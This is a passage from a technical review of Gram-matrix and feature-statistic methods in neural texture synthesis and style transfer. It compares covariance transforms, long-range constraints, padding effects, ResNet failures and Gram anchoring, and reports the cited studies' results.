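| Gram matrices of conv1_1 and pool1 to pool4 | 177,000 | Hardly any loss of quality |
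| The same five layers, 64 principal components each | 10,000 | Little further effect |
| Channel means of the same five layers | 1,024 | "Interesting textures" |

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a layer's feature vectors vary most. Gatys and colleagues kept the first 64 directions in each layer and computed the Gram matrix of the features along them. In pool4, this replaces the 512 channels with 64 combinations of them, which reduces the number of distinct Gram matrix entries from 131,328 to 2,080.

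Some of the redundancy comes from the Gram matrix's limited rank. For a 256 × 256 image, pool4 has 256 positions and 512 channels, so its Gram matrix has rank at most 256, and at most 98,432 of its entries can vary independently. Even so, the 177,000-number model has nearly as many statistics as the image has colour values (196,608). The 10,000-number model has only about a twentieth as many statistics as colour values and still produces good textures, so good textures don't require enough constraints to determine every pixel. Gatys and colleagues call these reductions ad hoc and judged the results by eye.

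Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, synthesized textures by matching only means. They took the spatial mean of every channel in one layer of each block of VGG16, a slightly shallower relative of VGG-19, plus the means of the red, green and blue values, for a total of 1,475 numbers. Starting from a random image, they used gradient descent to match all of these means and obtained textures that look similar to the originals. Across three examples, they judged the quality to be between that of Portilla and Simoncelli's model, which uses 710 statistics, and that of a Gram model with about 306,000.

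The model probably benefits from one of their changes to the network, which replaced maximum pooling with the square root of a local weighted average of squared responses. With equal weights, the responses 1 and 1 pool to 1, while 0 and 2 pool to 1.41, although both pairs have mean 1. The means of the next layer therefore carry information about a channel's local spread. The model is "means only" in the sense that its loss compares only means, but the layers underneath have already computed squares and combinations.

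Ding and colleagues built these means into DISTS, a measure of how much a distorted image differs from the original. Older measures compare images position by position, so they penalise a fresh patch of the same grass as heavily as real damage. For each channel, DISTS combines two similarities. The texture term compares the means μ_x and μ_y of the channel in the two images:

l = (2 μ_x μ_y + c) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + c)

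Here c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The term is 1 when the means agree and falls as they move apart. The structure term uses the covariance between the channel's responses to the two images at corresponding positions, so it does depend on layout. DISTS is one minus a weighted sum of all these terms. Ding and colleagues fitted the weights to match human quality ratings and to give a low distance between two crops of the same texture.

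Ding and colleagues tested DISTS on 105 synthetic versions of 21 textures made by five algorithms. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the best of the earlier texture measures. On a second set, in which ten people each ranked 15 versions of ten textures, the figures were 0.91 and 0.80. DISTS contains no products of different channels. Its structure term can contribute little when every image is synthetic, because the details never line up with the original, so its performance in the first test presumably comes mostly from the means. They did not test a version of DISTS with Gram entries added, so these results don't show whether correlations would bring it closer to human ratings.

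The Gram matrix does seem to help in synthesis from VGG-19, where Risser and colleagues generally got better textures with it than with channel means alone. Like Ding and colleagues' ranking, this suggests that correlations improve a texture that the means already make recognisable.

A network trained to model textures needs far fewer statistics. Zhao and Simoncelli (2026), in *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, learned 512 of them by training a model to remove noise from a million texture patches. The model uses two encoders with the same design but separately trained weights. Each statistic is the product of a channel from the first encoder and the corresponding channel from the second, summed over positions. This resembles a Gram entry, but the model computes one product per channel instead of one for every pair of channels. An earlier version used plain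 averages from a single encoder. It already worked far better than their initial design, and the products improved the results further.

Zhao and Simoncelli compared their model with the 177,000-number Gram model on 5,640 images, using DreamSim, a learned measure of visual similarity. On the 599 most homogeneous images, their model was better for 411, the Gram model was better for 118, and 70 were ties. On the rest, the two performed about equally, with their model better for 1,987 images and the Gram model for 1,994. Increasing the number of statistics in their model to 1,024 brought no noticeable gain. Products of channels are useful, but a small learned selection of them does as well as the full set. The comparison favours Zhao and Simoncelli's model in one respect, since its encoders were trained on textures, while the Gram model's VGG-19 was trained on images of objects.

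### Matching the full covariance

AdaIN leaves the correlations between channels unchanged. A transform that changes them has to mix channels, by multiplying each feature vector x of the photograph by a full matrix T:

t(x) = μ_s + T(x − μ_c)

Here μ_c and μ_s are the channel means of the photograph's and the painting's features, and Σ_c and Σ_s are their covariance matrices. The new features have covariance T Σ_c Tᵀ, so matching the painting's covariance requires T Σ_c Tᵀ = Σ_s.

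In *Universal Style Transfer via Feature Transforms*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2017) solve this in two steps. Whitening multiplies the centred features by Σ_c^(−1/2), which gives every channel variance 1 and every pair of channels correlation 0. Colouring then multiplies by Σ_s^(1/2), which introduces the painting's variances and correlations. The square root of a covariance matrix is the symmetric matrix, with no negative eigenvalues, whose square is the covariance matrix. When the researchers whitened the features of *The Starry Night* and decoded them without colouring, the layout survived and the brushstrokes disappeared.

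Their system applies the transform at five layers of VGG-19, from relu5_1 down to relu1_1, and decodes an image after each. They trained the decoders only to reconstruct photographs, whereas Huang and Belongie also used paintings to train their decoder.

Suppose the photograph's two channels are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, while the painting's each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4. AdaIN multiplies both channels by √5, which corrects the variances but leaves the covariance at 0. Whitening changes nothing here, and colouring uses the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). A feature vector that differed from the mean by (1, 0) then differs by (2, 1), so an unusually strong response in the first channel also strengthens the response in the second.

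### The free rotation

The covariance condition does not determine T. After whitening, the features have the same spread in every direction, so rotating them leaves their covariance unchanged. If Q is any rotation or reflection of the channel space, then

T = Σ_s^(1/2) Q Σ_c^(−1/2)

also gives the painting's covariance. For 512 channels, Q has 130,816 free parameters.

In the example, a quarter turn before colouring gives the matrix with rows (1, −2) and (2, −1). The new features again have variances 5 and covariance 4. But colouring alone would move a vector that differs from the mean by (0, 1) to (1, 2), and with the quarter turn it moves to (−2, −1). A position with an unusually strong response in the second channel therefore ends up with below-average responses in both. The features still match the painting's statistics but have lost their link to the photograph's content. Lu, Zhao and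 colleagues (2019), in *A Closed-form Solution to Universal Style Transfer*, tried random rotations on real images, and the results varied greatly even though the covariances matched every time.

Lu and colleagues settle the choice by adding a form of the content loss. Among all matrices T that match the covariance, they choose the one that minimises the average squared distance between x and t(x):

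T = Σ_c^(−1/2) (Σ_c^(1/2) Σ_s Σ_c^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_c^(−1/2)

*Wasserstein Style Transfer* (Mroueh, 2019) derives the same formula from optimal transport, the problem behind the Wasserstein distance. Among the maps that turn one normal (Gaussian) distribution into another, the one given by this matrix moves the features by the smallest average squared distance. If the photograph and the painting in the example have equal means, that distance is 4 for colouring and 12 for the version with the quarter turn.

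Mroueh shows that the formula reduces to AdaIN if both covariance matrices are diagonal, meaning that no two channels are correlated. It reduces to whitening and colouring if the matrices commute, meaning that they share principal directions. This is true in the small example because the photograph's covariance is the identity matrix. In general the principal directions differ, and whitening and colouring then moves the features further than necessary.

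Mroueh acknowledges that the features of real images aren't exactly Gaussian. The formula still matches the means and covariances, and no other map t(x) that matches them moves the features less. Only the stronger claim, that the two feature distributions become equal, depends on the Gaussian assumption.

### Do the off-diagonal terms improve the images?

Few studies isolate the effect of the off-diagonal terms. The closest is by Lu and colleagues, who put all three transforms into the same system of encoders and decoders. Fifty people rated stylised images from combinations of 16 photographs and 35 style images, on a scale from 1 to 5:

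| Transform | What it matches | Average rating | Content loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN | Means and variances | 2.00 | 0.167 |
| Whitening and colouring | Means and covariances | 2.67 | 0.296 |
| Optimal transport | Means and covariances, with least movement | 3.07 | 0.255 |

Matching the covariances raised the rating by 0.67. Choosing a better rotation raised it by another 0.40 with the same statistics, so more than a third of the total gain came from something the covariance doesn't determine. Lu and colleagues report no margins of error, and the winning method is their own. Both covariance transforms also had higher content losses than AdaIN, which shows that they changed the photograph more. Some people may have preferred the stronger stylisation, and a fairer test would have made its strength equal across the methods.

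The finished images don't necessarily keep the feature statistics that the transform produced. Lu and colleagues also measured the Gram loss of the outputs at five layers. At the deepest layer, the loss was 24.3 for whitening and colouring and 14.1 for AdaIN, even though whitening and colouring had matched the full covariance there. The decoder and the later, shallower steps presumably changed the deep features afterwards.

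In a visual comparison, Li, Fang and colleagues replaced whitening and colouring with histogram matching in each channel, which fixes the channel's whole distribution, including its mean and variance, but not its correlations with other channels. The colours of the style image carried over well, but its patterns broke into pieces, which they attribute to the missing correlations. Their explanation agrees with Risser and colleagues' finding that matching histograms alone can break up small structures. The result is good evidence that extra detail about single channels cannot replace information about pairs.

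Their user study is less informative about correlations. Whitening and colouring received 30.3 percent of the 1,200 votes cast by 80 people, the original AdaIN network 24.9 percent and Gatys and colleagues' method 16.4 percent. The AdaIN network works at one layer and has its own trained decoder, so it differs from whitening and colouring in much more than the covariances. Gatys and colleagues' method matched the paintings' covariances more closely than the AdaIN network did but received fewer votes.

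Kalischek and colleagues' survey included Li and colleagues' loss on means and standard deviations, which needs no decoder because it adjusts the pixels directly, as the Gram method does. The Gram method got 533 votes and Li and colleagues' loss got 443. Kalischek and colleagues had proposed neither method, but they ran each with its original settings, so the balance between style and content may also have differed. The AdaIN network, which transfers means and standard deviations in a single pass, got only 155 votes. How a method imposes the statistics therefore affected the votes much more than which of these two sets it used.

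A recent experiment on a related task also finds a small gain. In *Texture Interpolation as Texton Matching*, Madar, Oren and Avidan (2026) generated textures halfway between two others by moving the local feature vectors of one towards the other. They kept the encoder and decoder fixed and changed only the target of each vector. They scored the results by KID, an MMD between the deep features of generated and real images, where lower is better. On 200 pairs of textures, moving every vector towards the other texture's mean scored 0.025. The Gaussian transport map, which uses the full covariance, scored 0.022, and a soft matching of individual vectors scored 0.020. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, blending the vectors at corresponding positions scored 0.030 and the Gaussian map 0.024. In a second pretrained system, moving towards the mean did as well as the soft matching, at 0.0090 and 0.0093.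 These scores are for blends of two textures. Style transfer also has to preserve a photograph, so the free rotation can do more damage there.

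## Why are large-scale arrangement and regular patterns lost?

Channel means, covariances, Gram matrices and the sliced Wasserstein loss do not depend on the order of a layer's feature vectors. They therefore capture spatial structure only within receptive fields and through the overlap between them. The receptive fields in pool4, usually the deepest layer of the texture model, span almost half the width of a 256-pixel image but only about an eighth of the width of a 1,024-pixel one.

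This is why an ordinary photograph came out as scattered fragments when Gatys and colleagues synthesised it as a texture. Matching deeper layers produced larger fragments. The method is meant to give gravel a new arrangement, but a new arrangement is a failure for a brick wall, because the rows have to stay level and the joints have to alternate across the whole image. Overlapping receptive fields can make each brick fit the next, but small errors can add up over many bricks, and the loss doesn't compare distant rows.

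Matching deeper layers doesn't restore large-scale structure. Berger and Memisevic (2016), in *Incorporating Long-Range Consistency in CNN-Based Texture Generation*, matched layers up to pool5 for an image 264 pixels wide, about the width of a pool5 receptive field, and the result was still mostly unstructured. They point out that each Gram entry compares features at a single position. A layer would need separate channels for shifted copies of the same feature to record that one brick edge lies a certain distance from another, and it has too few channels for all the combinations. Liu, Gousseau and Xia (2016), in *Texture Synthesis Through Convolutional Neural Networks and Spectrum Constraints*, also tried a network with 7 × 7 filters and networks with more layers, and neither restored large-scale regularity.

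### How zero-padding preserves some positions

The yellow box that kept returning to the bottom left corner of Gatys and colleagues' textures is an exception. They traced it to channels that respond only along the image borders, probably because of zero-padding. Summing over positions removes the location of each response, but a channel that responds only in one place can still encode that location. For example, suppose channel B subtracts the value of the left neighbour from the value at the centre. On a uniform image with value 1, its response is 0 everywhere except in the first column, where the left neighbour is a padding zero and the response is 1. If channel A detects yellow, G_AB measures how much yellow lies along the left edge. Another filter can mark the bottom edge in the same way, and a deeper unit can combine the two to mark the corner.

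Gatys and colleagues mentioned the effect only in a footnote, but later experiments support their explanation. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) reports that a VGG network trained without padding did much worse at segmenting images and finding their most prominent objects, two tasks that benefit from knowing positions.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested whether channel averages over the whole image can retain position. They placed a small picture in one square of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to identify the square from these averages alone. It was right every time, even on a 7 × 7 grid. Accuracy was also perfect when they padded with reflected or repeated border values instead of zeros. When they randomly shuffled the channels in a similar network, accuracy on the 7 × 7 grid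 fell to 21 percent. They trained these networks to report position, so the experiment shows that channel averages can contain position information, but not how much of it VGG-19's Gram matrices contain.

One remedy is to leave out the padding. Snelgrove (2017) does this in *High-Resolution Multi-Scale Neural Texture Synthesis* because border effects are especially troublesome when the new image and the example differ in size, and therefore in their proportion of border positions. One version of *GramStatTexNet* wraps each image around so that its left edge adjoins its right edge. This removes the border but assumes that the texture can tile without a seam.

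### Why a perfect match can still scramble a checkerboard

Suppose a layer has 4 × 4 positions and two channels. Eight positions have the feature vector (1, 0) and eight have (0, 1), arranged like a checkerboard. These 16 vectors can be arranged in 12,870 ways, only two of which are checkerboards. All 12,870 arrangements have the same feature distribution, so even the sliced Wasserstein loss, which Heitz and colleagues used to demonstrate the failure, is zero between any two of them.

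In a real network, deeper layers can detect a fine checkerboard because their receptive fields cover several squares. The problem returns when the squares are large compared with the receptive fields of the deepest layers.

Comparing neighbouring vectors distinguishes a checkerboard from a grid split into two uniform halves, and the comparison is still a stationary statistic. In a 4×4 checkerboard of (1, 0) and (0, 1), no vector equals the one beside or below it. If the left half of the grid contains only (1, 0) and the right half only (0, 1), 8 of the 12 horizontal pairs are equal.

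### Comparing features with shifted copies

Berger and Memisevic build this comparison into the Gram matrix by shifting one copy of the feature maps before multiplying:

G^δ_ij = (1/M) Σ_k F_ik F_j,k+δ

Here k+δ is the position δ columns to the right of k, and the sum leaves out positions where k+δ would fall outside the map. A second matrix uses a shift of δ rows instead. The new loss is half the sum of the squared differences in the horizontal and vertical matrices, and Berger and Memisevic add it to the ordinary Gram loss for several shifts and layers.

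With δ = 1, the AA entry is 0 in both directions for the checkerboard, but 4/16 in the horizontal matrix for the layer split into halves. Alternating columns give 0 horizontally and 6/16 vertically, so both directions are needed to distinguish them from the checkerboard. In this small layer, only the two checkerboards have zero AA and BB entries in both directions.

The best shift depends on the texture. For a brick wall synthesised from pool2 alone, shifts of 4 or 8 positions worked well. These equal 16 and 32 pixels, because two pooling steps have shrunk the maps by a factor of four. Shifts of 16 or 32 positions skipped the neighbouring bricks and didn't help. Berger and Memisevic therefore use a fixed set of shifts for each layer. The smallest is 2 positions, and the largest ranges from 64 positions in pool1 to 8 in pool4. The largest shift is 128 pixels in every layer, a third of the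 width of their 384-pixel images. Shifts that were too long for a texture did no visible harm.

The method improved regular textures, and a synthesised face kept its eyes level and its chin below its mouth. But it took about 80 percent longer than the ordinary Gram loss. It also matches about 2.3 million additional numbers, five times the number of colour values in the image. Many of these numbers are redundant. Berger and Memisevic report that the results remained diverse, but they judged this by eye. The shifts run only along rows and columns, so the loss constrains diagonal relations only indirectly.

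The same construction works with other transformations. When Berger and Memisevic mirrored one copy of the feature maps instead of shifting it, the synthesised textures reproduced the symmetry of the example.

*Deep Correlations for Texture Synthesis* (Sendik and Cohen-Or, 2017) compares deep features with shifted copies of themselves to capture a texture's self-similarity, using all shifts instead of a selected set. The products of a channel with its shifted copies form its autocorrelation, which peaks at shifts equal to the period of a repeating pattern. The method combines a loss term for these correlations with the Gram loss and terms for smoothness and diversity. It can reproduce large structures, but Heitz and colleagues describe it as at least ten times slower than the ordinary Gram loss, and its four loss terms need careful weighting.

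Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2022), in *High-Resolution Neural Texture Synthesis with Long-Range Constraints*, use only autocorrelations, without Gram matrices. They compute a channel's autocorrelation at all shifts together from the squared magnitudes of its Fourier transform, which describes the channel as a sum of waves. For very structured textures, the results were sometimes clearly better than those of the other methods they tried, even though the loss contains no products of different channels. On other textures, the method failed or produced artefacts.

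Repetition in time presents the same problem. Antognini, Hoffman and Weiss (2018), in *Synthesizing Diverse, High-Quality Audio Textures*, added an autocorrelation term to an audio Gram loss to preserve rhythm.

### Constraining the spectrum

Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to the pixels. An image's power spectrum gives the strength of each wave in its Fourier transform and contains the same information as the autocorrelation of the pixels at every shift. A brick wall's spectrum has sharp peaks at the frequencies of its rows and joints. The Gram matrix of conv1_1 holds related information, but only for pixels within a 3 × 3 window.

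The Fourier transform of an image also has phases, which determine where the crests of each wave fall. At each step of the optimisation, Liu and colleagues compute the closest image to the current one that has the example's spectrum. For a greyscale image, this means keeping the current phases and replacing the strengths with those of the example. If x̂ is the current image and x̃ is this corrected version, the added loss is

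(β/2) ‖x̂ − x̃‖²

where β sets its weight. Its gradient is β(x̂ − x̃), so it pulls the pixels directly towards the corrected image. For colour images, the correction shifts the phases of all three colour channels together, which preserves the example's relations between colours.

Matching the spectrum alone can reproduce only textures made of small, evenly scattered details. Adding it to the Gram loss restored the large-scale order of a checkerboard and two brick walls. It made a façade with rows of windows more regular but not fully convincing, and it failed on one texture with a more complex layout. Matching the spectrum adds negligible computation.

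Choosing β is harder. Liu and colleagues report that the constraint did no harm where Gram matrices were already sufficient, but Gonthier and colleagues found that the high values of β that suit regular textures can spoil irregular ones. Gonthier and colleagues had no automatic way to set β.

### Working at several scales

Shrinking an image lets a receptive field of the same size cover more of the scene. Snelgrove repeatedly blurs the image and halves its width, then matches Gram matrices at all five sizes at once, using only two layers, pool1 and conv3_2. A conv3_2 receptive field is 32 pixels wide, which on the smallest copy corresponds to 512 pixels of the original. The method matches about 175,000 numbers, almost the same as the 177,000 in Gatys and colleagues' five-layer model, so its better large-scale structure comes from the scales at which it measures the statistics, not from measuring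 more of them.

Gonthier and colleagues synthesise a small version from noise, enlarge it, and use it as the starting image for the next size, repeating this up to full size. Each stage uses the ordinary Gram loss. At full size, the loss still does not constrain the large-scale layout, but the optimiser starts from a good layout and mostly refines the detail.

Using too many scales leads to copying. For images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, halving the size twice gave the best results. With three halvings the output closely resembled the example, and with four it was almost a copy. After two halvings, the smallest image still has slightly more colour values than there are Gram entries. After three it has only 49,152 colour values, so very few images other than the example may match the statistics.

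Gonthier and colleagues also asked 93 people to compare five methods on 20 textures, and obtained 3,170 judgements of overall structure and the same number of detail. They fitted a model that gives each method a score, with the difference between two scores determining how often people prefer one method to the other. The scores in the 2020 preprint of this work imply these preferences over Gatys and colleagues' original method:

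| Method | Preferred for overall structure | Preferred for detail |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse to fine | 94% | 83% |
| Coarse to fine, with spectrum constraint | 94% | 72% |
| Snelgrove's method | 90% | 73% |
| Sendik and Cohen-Or's method | 49% | 19% |

The spectrum constraint improved the overall structure of regular textures, and people would prefer the version with it about 71 percent of the time, though they still preferred the detail of the version without it. Most participants were volunteer doctoral students or researchers, and the two leading methods are Gonthier and colleagues' own, but the advantage over the original method is large. The coarse-to-fine method took about an hour per image, compared with 30 minutes for the original, 40 for Snelgrove's method and about a day for Sendik and Cohen-Or's.

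### Labelling positions

Heitz and colleagues restore regular patterns by adding a numeric tag to each feature vector. The tag encodes the pixel's coordinates within one period of the pattern. If the pattern repeats every 40 pixels, the pixels in columns 15, 55 and 95 of a row share a tag. The gaps between tags are larger than any difference between the projected features, so sorting the projections groups positions with the same tag. The tags then cancel when the loss subtracts one sorted list from the other. This is equivalent to matching a separate feature distribution for each tag. On the 4 × 4 checkerboard, using one tag for the dark squares and another for the light ones leaves only the correct arrangement.

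Heitz and colleagues add tags only to the first two layers of VGG-19, which adds little computation. For simple periodic textures, their results were comparable to Sendik and Cohen-Or's. But the user has to know the period and supply the tags, because the method doesn't detect the regularity in the example.

Yin avoids tags by also comparing whole columns of each feature map. Each sample lists a channel's responses from top to bottom, and the sliced Wasserstein loss projects these lists and sorts the results. The loss therefore depends on the order of responses within a column but not on the order of the columns. This can preserve vertical structure, but it also ties features to their height in the example, so the statistic is no longer fully stationary. The extra term increased the run time from about 27 to 34 seconds for 256 × 256 images.

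Adding one coarser scale improved Yin's results further, but with two, 4 of 34 textures came out as copies of their examples. Yin's numerical scores measure similarity to the example, so copying cannot lower them.

### The Gram matrix between positions

A layer has a second Gram matrix, which does preserve layout. The usual one multiplies pairs of channels and sums over positions. The other multiplies the responses at pairs of positions and sums over channels:

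S_kl = Σ_i F_ik F_il = f_k · f_l

Each entry measures the similarity between the feature vectors at positions k and l. The kernel form of the Gram loss uses the same inner products, but it averages their squares over all pairs of positions, which removes the layout.

In the earlier two-channel example, the feature vectors at the four positions are (1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the first and last changes S_11 from 2 to 1 but leaves the channel matrix G unchanged, so G records which features occur together but not where. Rotating all four vectors by 90 degrees changes G_AB from 1 to −1 but leaves S unchanged, because a rotation preserves inner products. S therefore records which positions resemble each other but not which features they contain.

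*DINOv3* (2025) uses the position matrix to train a 7-billion-parameter vision model without labels. The model divides an image into small square patches and computes a feature vector for each. During long training runs, its image classification kept improving, but its segmentation, which involves labeling every part of an image, got worse after about 200,000 steps. The patches' feature vectors had begun to resemble those of unrelated patches in the same image.

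The remedy, Gram anchoring, adds the loss

‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

where the rows of X_S are the current model's patch vectors, scaled to length one, and those of X_G come from an earlier version of the model. The features can continue to change as long as the similarities between patches stay close to the earlier ones.

This loss was added after a million training steps and improved segmentation within the next 10,000. On the ADE20k benchmark, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 50.3 to 53.6 percent, and to 55.7 percent when the earlier model received images at twice the resolution. Classification accuracy barely changed, from 88.2 to 88.0 percent. Results were worse when the earlier model came from step one million, because its patch similarities had already deteriorated. *HERO* (2026) applies the same method to a model for microscope images of tissue, with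 the earlier model taken from step 200,000.

The freedom to rotate features also limits this method. Because the loss compares patches only within one view of an image, the features of another view could in principle rotate differently. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that matching similarities within a view does not explicitly make features consistent across views. In its tests, anchoring to a model from the earlier DINO family substantially improved how well a medium-sized model matched corresponding points, but the improvement was not consistent in a larger model.

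## What does Gram matching reveal about the network that supplies the features?

The Gram loss has the same formula for every network, but the images it produces depend on which network supplies the features. VGG-19 gives better textures than many newer networks that recognise objects more accurately. Its Gram matrices also contain enough information to identify the object in a photograph, so some researchers suspect that networks recognise objects using much the same statistics that reproduce a texture.

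### Architecture and weights

Gatys and colleagues repeated their texture synthesis with a network very similar to AlexNet in place of VGG. The new textures didn't fully match the structure of the example, even with all layers in the loss, and a regular grid covered them. Gatys and colleagues attribute the grid to this network's larger receptive fields and strides. AlexNet's first layer moves an 11 × 11 filter four pixels at a time, so each column of pixels falls under either two or three positions of the filter, in a repeating pattern. The gradient then probably changes some pixels more than others in the same pattern. When they gave the VGG architecture random weights, synthesis failed altogether, and they concluded that trained features are crucial.

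Later work got textures from some untrained networks under particular conditions. Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, used a single convolutional layer, which in their best version had 1,024 channels, with random filters of eight sizes from 3 × 3 to 55 × 55 pixels. Its textures sometimes rivalled or surpassed VGG-19's, especially for regular patterns such as brick walls. They also multiplied the loss by 10⁷ to keep the optimiser from stopping too early, and they suspect that early stopping caused the failure in 2015. The samples varied less than VGG-19's. With 1,024 channels, the Gram matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, more than twice the number of colour values in a 256 × 256 image, so some of the quality may come from staying close to the example. Other results with "random" weights need more caution.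 Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, point out that one well-known study drew several sets of weights for each layer and kept the set that best reconstructed the target image.

Some trained networks also produce visibly better textures than others, as de Paolis and colleagues found when they ran the same synthesis on 12 of them, using five layers at comparable depths in each.

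### Why residual networks stylise badly

Residual networks, or ResNets, usually beat VGG-19 at recognising objects but do badly at style transfer. A ResNet consists of blocks, and each block adds its input to the output of its convolutions:

F_new = max(0, R(F) + F)

Here F is the input to the block and R(F) is what the convolutions compute from it. The path that carries F around the convolutions is called a shortcut, or residual connection.

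Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by changing parts of the architecture, using random weights to rule out differences in training. Removing the shortcuts from ResNet-50, a 50-layer ResNet, greatly improved its stylised images. Making its filters, blocks and pooling more like VGG's brought a smaller improvement. Putting the shortcuts back into this VGG-like network produced the worst images of all.

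Wang and colleagues argue that shortcuts let a few responses grow very large. F has passed through a rectifier, so it is never negative. A response grows wherever R(F) is positive and shrinks only where it is negative. For example, a response of 3 becomes 6 after three blocks that each add 1. In the deep layers of the networks with shortcuts, they found a few very strong responses among many weak ones.

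The Gram loss then depends mostly on the strong responses. Suppose one channel has the response 10 everywhere and another has the response 1. An error of 10 percent in the strong channel raises its average squared response from 100 to 121 and its average product with the weak channel from 10 to 11. The product appears twice in the Gram matrix, so the error adds 441 + 1 + 1 = 443 to the sum of squared differences. Losing the weak channel completely lowers its average squared response from 1 to 0 and the product from 10 to 0, which adds 1 + 100 + 100 = 201, less than half as much. The optimiser therefore reproduces a few dominant patterns of the painting and does little to match the rest. Gatys and colleagues partly prevent this by rescaling VGG-19 so that every filter has the same mean response.

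Wang and colleagues' remedy changes the loss and leaves the network alone. Before computing the content and Gram losses, they apply a softmax to each layer, which exponentiates every response and divides it by the sum over all channels and positions. They call this activation smoothing. To test it, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two images more closely resembled the style image, with 30 people for each comparison. The table shows how often people chose the image made with smoothing:

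| Network with smoothing | Against the same network without it, trained | The same, random weights | Against ordinary VGG-19, both trained | The same, both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 84.3% | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 65.3% | 89.3% | 65.3% | 81.3% |
| Wide ResNet | 67.7% | 94.6% | 62.7% | 74.7% |
| VGG-19 | 51.7% | 55.7% | – | – |

The margins of error are about 3 to 6 percentage points. Smoothing clearly helped the three networks that Wang and colleagues class as having shortcuts and made little difference to VGG-19, as their explanation predicts. But people judged only the resemblance to the painting, not whether the photograph was still recognisable. The study compared trained networks only with other trained networks, and random networks only with other random ones, so it doesn't measure what training contributes. Style transfer is an easier test for a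 random network than texture synthesis, because the optimisation usually starts from the photograph, which supplies the layout. This may be why a random VGG did well here after failing to synthesise textures from noise.

The reason the softmax helps is less certain. It evens out only small responses. For example, it reduces the ratio between responses of 1 and 0.1 from 10 to about 2.5, but raises the ratio between responses of 10 and 1 from 10 to about 8,100. Wang and colleagues also report that multiplying all responses by a constant below 0.1 worked. This leaves the peaks as dominant as before, but multiplies the content loss by the square of the constant and the Gram loss by its fourth power. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a different balance between the two losses, or from how the optimiser handles their size. Shortcuts could then worsen results partly by making responses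 large overall, as well as by making them uneven.

Brendel and Bethge (2019) found in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* that distant parts of an image interact more strongly in ResNets than in VGG-16, and they think this might be another reason Gram matching fails with ResNets. Wang and colleagues' results make this less likely to be the main cause. Random ResNets also fail, although they have learned no such interactions, and smoothing helps a trained ResNet without changing its weights.

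### Networks trained to resist attacks

An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, in a way chosen to make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training adds such images to the training data to make the network more robust. *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer* (Nakano, 2019) found that it also improves style transfer with ResNets. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) reports the same for a smaller ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs.

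*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses the hypothesis that VGG's early layers are already about as robust as those of an adversarially trained network. Wang and colleagues object that a VGG with random weights, which has learned nothing from data, also transfers style well. They conclude that any such robustness must come from the architecture.

*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) found that adversarially robust networks use larger-scale image features and rely less on fine textures than ordinary networks do. If this is also true of the networks used for style transfer, adversarial training improves a network's style transfer while reducing its reliance on fine texture, so good stylisation is poor evidence that a network recognises objects by their texture.

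### Transformers and diffusion models

Extreme responses also occur in newer networks. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* compares VGG-19 with three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them through attention. Unlike VGG-19's features, the transformers' features contained outliers so large that the researchers capped the values at the 95th percentile. They then averaged the features over the patches rather than computing Gram matrices. Masui and colleagues had also blamed extreme feature values when covariance matching failed in diffusion-model layers where AdaIN worked. Gram matrices multiply responses together, which exaggerates outliers, so a Gram loss on such features would probably need smoothing too.

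The 2026 comparison also measured whether images that are close together in one network's features are close together in another's. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, agreement between VGG-19 and the transformers was about 0.75 for photographs of objects and 0.5 for photographs of textures. It was weak for textures synthesised by matching VGG-19's Gram matrices, although agreement among the three transformers remained strong. A ranking of textures by similarity may therefore depend on which network supplies the features.

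### Reading object labels from a Gram matrix

Gatys and colleagues also tested how much their texture statistics reveal about objects. They computed the Gram matrix of every ImageNet training image at a given layer and trained a linear classifier to predict the object from the matrix entries. Accuracy was higher for deeper layers. At pool5, the last pooling layer, the classifier's top five guesses included the correct label for 87.7 percent of the validation images. The full VGG-19 network reached 88.6 percent on the same central 224 × 224 pixel crops.

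A classifier can identify an object without using the positions of its features, even though synthesis from Gram matrices breaks objects into scattered fragments. Gatys and colleagues explain that recognition doesn't depend on where an object is, and that when an object shifts, the features in a convolutional layer shift with it.

The classifier's formula shows what it can use. For each class it has a table of weights A_ij, and its score is

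Σ_ij A_ij G_ij = Σ_k Σ_ij A_ij F_ik F_jk

The inner sum on the right depends only on the feature vector at position k, so the classifier scores each position separately and adds up the scores.

But by the receptive-field rule given earlier, a pool5 response has a field 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the crop. The field of the central position includes the whole crop, and the field of a corner position covers about two-thirds of the crop's width. A pool5 feature vector can therefore record how the parts of an object fit together, and discarding the positions of the vectors doesn't remove this information.

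The Gram matrix also discards very little of this layer. For a 224 × 224 crop, pool5 has 49 positions and 512 channels, or 25,088 responses. As shown earlier, the Gram matrix determines these responses except for a rotation or reflection that mixes the positions. For 49 positions, this transformation has 1,176 free parameters, less than 5 percent of the number of responses. With 131,328 distinct entries and 1,000 classes, the linear classifier has about 131 million weights, slightly more than VGG-19's own three fully connected layers. Its accuracy, almost as high as the original network's, is therefore not very surprising. The result would be more informative about texture if it came from a layer with small receptive fields, but accuracy was lower at those layers.

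### Recognition from small patches

Brendel and Bethge tested small receptive fields directly by building BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 with most of the 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters so that each response depends only on a small patch of the image. A linear classifier scores every patch for each class, and the network averages the scores over the image. The name refers to older "bag-of-features" methods, which counted local features and ignored their arrangement.

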